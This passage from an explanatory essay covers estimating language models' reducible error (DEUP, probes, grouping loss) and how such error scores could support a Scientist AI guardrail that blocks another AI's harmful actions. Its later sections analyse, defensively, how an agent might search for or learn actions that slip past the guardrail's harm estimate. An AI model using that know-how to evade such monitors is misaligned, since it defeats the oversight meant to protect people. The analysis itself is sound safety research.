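The trivia-trained predictor's ranking of questions transferred to other tasks better than the scale of its probabilities. On arithmetic, it ranked questions almost as well as a predictor trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On the last-word task, it gave uniformly low probabilities and did worse than a constant prediction of 50%. DEUP subtracts a noise estimate from predicted error, so it needs predictions on the right scale, and good ranking alone would not be enough.

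The predictions did respond to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the prediction rose to 78%. DEUP's dataset-dependent features serve a similar purpose.

The predictor may mostly learn how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

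Another approach builds uncertainty into the model's training. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025) describes one such method, IB-EDL, from the same evidential family as the network that did best on CIFAR-10H. IB-EDL reduced overconfidence by about 70% without lowering accuracy. This improves calibration, which concerns total error, but it doesn't show whether the method can separate ignorance from noise. The theorems of Bengs and colleagues give reason to doubt that it can.

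### A larger model as the noise floor

The true distribution of free-form text is unknown, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues use a larger language model as a stand-in for it. When a small model is uncertain about a token, they count its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is not uncertain, and as approximately aleatoric if it is.

They then test whether the small model's internal activations can be used to tell which case applies. They train a linear probe, a classifier that uses one weighted sum of these activations, to predict whether the large model's entropy is high or close to zero. They compare only tokens on which the small model's entropy lies in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits, because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. They also balance the two classes and match the preceding tokens.

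With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own entropy. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, scored 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The probe transferred less well with two smaller Pythia models, scoring 0.67 on code.

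These figures come from an easier task than a practical system would face, because the tests left out tokens on which the large model's entropy fell between the ranges used to define the two classes. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from about 85% to about 75%. The two classes are also unbalanced in real text. If only 5% of uncertain tokens were epistemic, and a probe classified 86% of each class correctly, about three quarters of the tokens it flagged as epistemic would be false positives.

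In DEUP's terms, the probe predicts the noise rather than the loss. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues infer ignorance by comparing this noise with the small model's entropy, so their method can miss confident mistakes. If the small model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.99 and "Sweden" 0.01 after the longer Vänern prompt, its entropy is 0.056 nats, while its excess risk is 4.6 nats.

An error predictor trained on the small model's actual losses could catch such mistakes. The large model's loss on the same tokens could serve as the noise estimate, much as the holdout model's loss does in reducible holdout loss. Subtracting it from the predicted loss would underestimate the small model's reducible error by the large model's own excess risk. For the most capable model available, though, there is no better model to provide the noise estimate.

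*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* does not need a larger model when the question comes with a supporting text. It approximates the true distribution with an idealised, perfectly prompted version of the same model, and derives an upper bound on the epistemic part of the token-level uncertainty. This epistemic part is close to excess loss, but it excludes error due to knowledge that no prompt can draw out of the model.

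### Letting the model see an answer first

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also try a method that needs no larger model at prediction time and no training. They put one of the small model's candidate tokens after the prompt, add a marker for a new document, and repeat the prompt. If the model was missing a fact, it should tend to copy the candidate, but if many continuations are valid, the candidate should have little effect on its prediction. Pair prediction similarly lets a model see one outcome before it predicts another.

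The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, well below the trained probe. The method failed on Pythia models, which scored about 0.54. Ordinary language models aren't trained to use a repeated prompt in this way, so the result depends on behavior they happened to acquire.

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to whole answers. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and include its earlier answers in the prompt. If the model is unsure only because the question has several valid answers, seeing an earlier answer shouldn't change the probabilities of the next. The strength of the dependence gives a lower bound on the divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the true one. This bound is an estimate of excess loss that works even when no single answer has a high probability.

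But this lower bound can be zero even when the excess loss is large. This happens when a model gives the same wrong answer with certainty whatever the prompt contains, because its answers then show no dependence. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) studies models that repeat a wrong answer in this way, and finds that different models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones precisely when a single model's answers are consistent.

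MIT News describes tests of a total-uncertainty score that combines the two signals. On ten tasks, including translation and mathematical reasoning, the score identified unreliable outputs better than either signal alone. The epistemic part worked best when a question had one correct answer and could do worse on open-ended tasks. These tests concern total error, not reducible error alone. Like an ensemble, the score also misses mistakes that the models share.

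### Errors that calibration hides

Some questions put to language models have irreducible noise and many recorded outcomes. For example, a prompt can describe a person in the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and ask whether that person's income exceeds a certain amount. People who match the same description have different incomes, so even the best predictor makes mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested 17 language models on five tasks of this kind. The models' probabilities were informative but badly calibrated.

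*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) estimates how far such probabilities are from the truth, using only the model's inputs, its probabilities and the outcomes. Of the recent language-model studies here, it comes closest to DEUP's target because it estimates excess loss on questions with noise.

The average excess risk is the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss. Calibration loss is the distance between the model's probability and the average rate among all inputs that receive that probability. Grouping loss is the distance from that average to the true rates of the individual inputs. For squared loss, grouping loss is the variance of the true rates among inputs with the same predicted probability.

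In the earlier example, two equal groups have true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If the model predicts 0.8 for both, the calibration loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's true rate is 0.2 from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The average excess risk is the sum of the two losses, 0.05. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss by moving the prediction to 0.7, but the grouping loss remains. Multicalibration would require the model to correct the grouping loss too, if the tests could pick out the groups.

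*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) had already used grouping loss to show that the reliability of a language model's confidence varies between groups. Varoquaux's talk gives the example of birth dates, where the calibration of a model's confidence depends on the person's nationality.

### Estimating grouping loss

The true rates are unknown, so Melo and colleagues pool outcomes from similar inputs. A summary of their paper on Papernotes, a website that summarises research, gives the procedure:

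1. Recalibrate the model's probabilities on a tenth of the labelled data.
2. Subtract the recalibrated probability from each outcome (0 or 1) to get a residual.
3. Fit a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions where the residuals are similar.
4. Average the residuals in each region, using data that did not shape the tree.

If region j contains a share p_j of the inputs and n_j residuals with mean r_j and variance v_j, the estimate is

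Σ p_j (r_j² − v_j/n_j)

Suppose a region contains 25 people with a true rate of 0.9 and a recalibrated probability of 0.7. The expected mean residual is 0.2, so its square should be 0.04. But the outcomes have a variance of 0.09, which raises the expected square by 0.09/25 = 0.0036. The second term removes this excess.

DEUP squares each error before averaging, so the noise stays in the result and has to be estimated separately. Melo and colleagues average first, which cancels most of the noise, so they need only one outcome per input. But errors in opposite directions cancel too. If the tree can't separate the biased coins in the earlier bag, the mean residual is zero and the estimate misses an excess risk of 0.16 on every coin. A finite tree therefore gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, although the estimate approaches the true value if the regions become fine enough as the data grow.

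### From probabilities to decisions

Excess decision risk is excess risk measured by the loss from a decision. Suppose acting unnecessarily has a loss of 4 and failing to act when necessary has a loss of 1. Acting is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is necessary is at least 0.8. Suppose also that a model predicts 0.7 for two groups whose true rates are 0.5 and 0.9, so it never acts. Not acting is right for the first group, so its excess decision risk is zero. For the second group, not acting has an expected loss of 0.9 and acting would have one of 0.4, so the excess is 0.5. Under squared loss, both groups have the same excess risk.

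Melo and colleagues estimate this quantity for each input by adding its region's mean residual to the recalibrated probability. If the corrected probability falls on the other side of the threshold, the estimated risk is the distance to the threshold multiplied by the scale of the costs. Otherwise it is zero.

The paper reports substantial grouping loss in language models, with less in larger models and in models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. An earlier version of the abstract gave the opposite result for instruction tuning, so that finding seems sensitive to how the estimate is made. According to Papernotes, the comparison covered 27 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on five census tasks, and the models' errors included underestimating the chance of a high income for experienced women with graduate degrees.

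Melo and colleagues also use excess decision risk to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. Varoquaux explains that a larger model won't help when the uncertainty is noise, as with a question about what shirt he is wearing today, but may well help with a question about Einstein's birth date. Melo and colleagues tested a sequence of Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the income task. Papernotes reports that the sequence was 4% more accurate than the largest model alone, at about 30% of its cost.

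Some of this gain may come from the labelled data rather than the larger models. The estimated risk is positive only where the corrected probability would reverse the small model's decision, so a user could reverse that decision without running another model. Comparing the sequence with this correction would show how much the larger models add.

### The missing test on a frontier model

None of these studies tests the full DEUP method on a frontier-scale language model. Kadavath and colleagues train a predictor of errors but don't subtract an estimate of the noise, and Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues predict a stand-in for the noise but not the loss. Melo and colleagues estimate excess loss, but only for yes-or-no outcomes and only as an average over a region. None of the models in these three studies has more than 70 billion parameters.

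Some of DEUP's features would also be hard to compute for models of that size. The density feature requires the training data, which developers of the most capable models rarely publish. An outside researcher could still record a model's errors on new questions, but would have to find other features whose relation to error holds when the subject changes. The trivia-trained predictor's results on the last-word task show how poorly calibrated the predictions can be without such features.

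## What could it offer a Scientist AI?

Yoshua Bengio, one of DEUP's co-authors, also leads work on Scientist AI, a proposed kind of AI system whose safety would depend on good estimates of its own uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. If the guardrail underestimates this probability, it can let a dangerous action through, so its designers need to know how far off its estimates can be.

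### A world model and an inference machine

The proposed system has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by their posterior probability. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the posterior-weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

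Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and have equal weight. One predicts a 40% chance that an action causes harm, and the other predicts no chance. The average is 20%, and most guardrails would block the action at that level. A model trained in the ordinary way could learn only the second theory and output a probability of zero.

The inference machine can learn from synthetic examples generated by the world model, so more computation can bring it closer to the exact posterior without new data. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on narrow domains with short theories. They also say that a network with limited training may miss a good theory altogether, or find roughly the right theories but get their details slightly wrong. For the second problem, they suggest estimating the size of the trained network's errors, putting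 a confidence interval around each probability, and using a stricter threshold where the interval is wide.

This suggestion resembles DEUP, but the source they cite for it is Angelopoulos and Bates (2023), an introduction to conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out examples to decide how wide an interval should be. The two other papers described below also don't mention DEUP when they discuss approximation error. Using DEUP in a Scientist AI is therefore an idea inferred from the two lines of work, and none of these papers proposes it.

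### Bounding the probability of harm

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only an unpopular theory predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Trusting the most pessimistic member would be safe but might block almost everything, so they also take into account how plausible each member's theory is. Here is an example with three theories:

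| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The weighted average is 0.052. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product, here C, and uses its harm probability of 0.40 as the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from a fixed source, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, the chosen theory's harm probability must be at least as high as the true theory's. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

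An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. For this case, the rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. With α = 0.2, the rule keeps A and B, and the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 0.40. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

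Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions and triggers an explosion if its reward is too high. There are 1,024 equally probable reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With small values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as the plain average.

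The proofs assume that the true theory is among the candidates and that the posterior is exact. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of a learned approximation as an open problem, partly because an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit them.

### Margins and abstention

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Their predictor learns from records that distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

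They add a safety margin to allow for approximation error. Suppose the network's probability is within 0.02 of the exact posterior on all but a small share of queries. To keep the posterior probability of harm below 0.05, the system should accept only estimates below 0.03. They recommend abstaining where the error may be large.

But the size of the margin has to be estimated. Bengio and colleagues assume that the error shrinks towards zero as computation grows, and leave measuring it to future work. One of the next steps they list is "an explicit estimator of the error" in the predicted risk, which would let the guardrail's threshold adapt to each decision. This is the closest any of the three papers comes to DEUP's error predictor, but Bengio and colleagues don't say how to train the estimator.

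Their design also allows a different check, in which a user asks the predictor whether the exact posterior probability is below 0.05. This is a mathematical question with a definite answer, so the predictor's confidence in its answer would reflect the limits of its computation. However, the same network would answer both this question and the original one, so one mistake could distort both answers.

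The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor whose errors combine to sustain a harmful plan. It does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computation. An error predictor would be most likely to help with these mistakes, because they need not follow any plan to evade it.

### Two gaps to measure

Bengio and colleagues distinguish two reasons a Scientist AI's answer can be wrong. The network can differ from the exact posterior, and the posterior can differ from the world. More computation can close the gap between network and posterior. The gap between posterior and world depends on the data, the prior and the candidate theories, and misspecification can keep it open no matter how much data arrives.

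Suppose the network gives an event a probability of 0.05, the exact posterior gives 0.10, and the true rate is 0.30. If DEUP's error predictor learns from real outcomes under squared loss, and the noise estimate is correct, the score is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the true rate, 0.25² = 0.0625. The squared difference between the network and the posterior is 0.0025, and between the posterior and the true rate it is 0.04. The remaining 0.02 arises because both errors are in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so if the network had predicted 0.30, its excess risk would be zero, even though its prediction would be 0.20 away from the posterior it was trained to match.

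To measure the gap between the network and the posterior, developers would need a better approximation of the posterior as the target. They could compute the posterior exactly on small problems. On larger ones, they could average over many sampled explanations, which Bengio and colleagues propose as a slower way to answer queries. This takes a lot of computation but doesn't require observing real outcomes.

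The slow answers are random, so their variance acts as noise. If two independent runs give 0.08 and 0.12, the network's errors relative to them are −0.03 and −0.07, and their product is 0.0021, close to the true squared gap of 0.0025. As with pairs of outcomes, the product is correct on average if the runs are unbiased. But if both runs leave out the same important theory, the estimate won't include the resulting error.

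To measure the gap between the posterior and the world, developers need outcomes that the network has not trained on. The measurement isolates this gap only if the network is already close to the posterior. If developers set aside old records for this, the posterior would be based on less evidence. They could instead score the network on new records before adding them to the next data set, as DEUP does in active learning. The 2026 design allows for a sequence of growing data sets, each with its own training run.

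### What an error score could add

An error predictor could be much faster than a search for cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of theories that their stronger bound requires is much harder than approximating the posterior. The guardrail would have to update this set as new data arrived and find the highest harm probability in it for each proposed action. An error predictor needs only one pass through a network, if its inputs are quick to compute. But DEUP's best results relied on density and variance features, and computing a variance from many sampled theories would remove much of the speed advantage.

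An error predictor trained on outcomes can also detect mistakes that all the sampled theories share. Suppose every theory gives a certain kind of action a harm probability of 0.01, but harm follows in 5% of cases. Every version of the harm bound is 0.01, but the average squared loss is about 0.049. If the forecast were right, the loss would average 0.0099, which is the self-entropy estimate. For forecasts below 0.5, an average loss above this estimate means that harm is more frequent than predicted, so the guardrail doesn't need repeated outcomes to estimate the noise here.

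Bengio and colleagues defend the Bayesian design by arguing that a broad enough prior includes the true theory, because their theories can be written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length. But the true theory only helps if the system finds it, and they concede in the 2025 proposal that no search can guarantee this.

A better objection to this use of DEUP is that the developers could have trained a second harm predictor directly on the same outcomes. In the example, the true rate of 5% can be calculated from the predicted loss of 0.049, using the same formula that recovers a classifier's correct probabilities from its losses. The error predictor therefore provides the same information as a second harm predictor would. It is still useful as an independent check, which can catch mistakes before the next training run. But the case for predicting losses rather than harm is stronger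 for the gap between the network and the posterior, where a model may be able to learn the size of an error without its direction.

The 2026 design needs a margin for that same gap. A single margin has to be large enough for the queries where the network does worst. If that margin is 0.04 and the limit on harm is 0.05, the guardrail rejects every estimate above 0.01. An error score could allow a smaller margin where the network is accurate. With a margin of 0.005, the guardrail would accept estimates up to 0.045.

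### From an average to a bound

The square root of a predicted squared gap is not a safe margin, because the prediction is an average over inputs that the error predictor cannot distinguish. Suppose the network matches the posterior exactly on 99 of 100 such inputs and is off by 0.2 on the last. The average squared gap is 0.0004, and its square root is 0.02, a tenth of the margin needed for the last input.

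A standard inequality turns the average into a bound that holds for most inputs. If the average squared gap is s, at most a share β of the inputs can have a gap of √(s/β) or more. With s = 0.0004 and β = 0.05, this margin of √(s/β) is about 0.09. That exceeds the whole harm limit of 0.05, so the guardrail would block every action of that kind. It could accept an action only if s were below 0.000125. Conformal prediction could give a narrower margin by using the distribution of held-out gaps, not just their average, but its guarantee also covers only most inputs.

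The 2026 paper has the same limitation. Its claim about margins allows for a small share of failures, and Bengio and colleagues say that a network with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries. The objection therefore applies to relying on any of these averages, not only DEUP's, for a decision that could be catastrophic.

The choice of loss matters too, because the guardrail works with log-odds. Suppose the network gives harm a probability of 0.0001 and the posterior gives 0.001. The squared gap is less than one millionth, although the log-odds are off by 2.3. Under log loss, the excess loss is about 0.0014 nats. But it is about the same when the network gives 0.5 and the posterior gives 0.526, where the log-odds are off by only 0.1. A margin derived from excess loss would therefore have to depend on the predicted probability as well.

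### Questions without outcomes

Nobody can check many of the answers a Scientist AI would give. A person's intentions, for example, are never directly observed. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, but only one of the two happens, so that comparison can't be checked either. Records of what people say don't solve this problem. If the data contain an engineer's statement that a test was safe, the network's loss on that record measures how well it predicts engineers' statements, not how well it judges safety.

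The exact posterior still gives a definite probability for each of these questions, so developers can train an error predictor on the gap between the network and the posterior. To train one on the gap between the posterior and the world, they could use facts that were hidden at first and later verified, such as measurements and program outputs. They would have to assume that the pattern of errors carries over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. That assumption may fail, since the language model that learned to predict its own success on trivia gave probabilities that were badly off on some other tasks.

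Rare harms provide few examples to learn from, even when the harms are observable. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of action causes harm less than once in 10,000 cases, developers would need about 30,000 comparable cases without any harm. They can't collect this data by trying the action if a single instance of the harm would be catastrophic.

A working guardrail also changes which outcomes anyone sees. Nobody finds out when it blocks a safe action, and people discover that it allowed a dangerous one only when there is an accident. The error predictor would therefore get training data on the most important errors only after they had done damage, unless developers could reproduce them in simulation.

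In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing among versions of a predictor by the errors they make after deployment, to avoid rewarding the predictor for its effects on the world. Using an error predictor's scores only to decide when the surrounding software should withhold an answer seems compatible with this rule, because that software may use explicit, audited safety criteria. But developers would break the rule if they used scores based on errors after deployment to decide which version of the main predictor to keep.

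### An agent that searches for mistakes

The proposed actions may come from an agent that tries many options until one passes. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate actions has a harm probability of 0.10 and the limit is 0.05. If the network's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, each candidate has a 0.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is 99.8%. A margin of 0.02 lowers this chance to about 21%. With the same margin and 10,000 candidates, it is about 90%.

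This calculation assumes that the agent searches blindly. If it can learn what the guardrail accepts, it can look for actions on which both the harm estimate and the error score are too low. Developers could train the error predictor on actions found by a similar search, using the slow approximation of the posterior to measure the errors. The system could also limit the number of attempts and spend more computation on queries with a high error score. Bengio and colleagues propose such extra computation at run time as a defence against attacks. None of these measures rules out a new kind of action for which both scores are too low.

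The most cautious way to use an error score would be only to trigger abstention. The guardrail would allow an action only if the harm estimate plus a margin is below the limit, and the error score could only raise that margin above its standard value. The error predictor can be wrong, and so could a third model added to check it. But under this rule, the error predictor's mistakes cannot make the guardrail allow an action that it would have blocked with the standard margin. This protection holds only if the developers don't lower the standard margin because they trust the score.

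This rule also loses one advantage of an error predictor, because the guardrail can no longer use a smaller margin where the network is accurate. Abstaining more often can also cause harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a system that withholds a flood warning because its error score is high may cause more harm than one that issues an uncertain warning.
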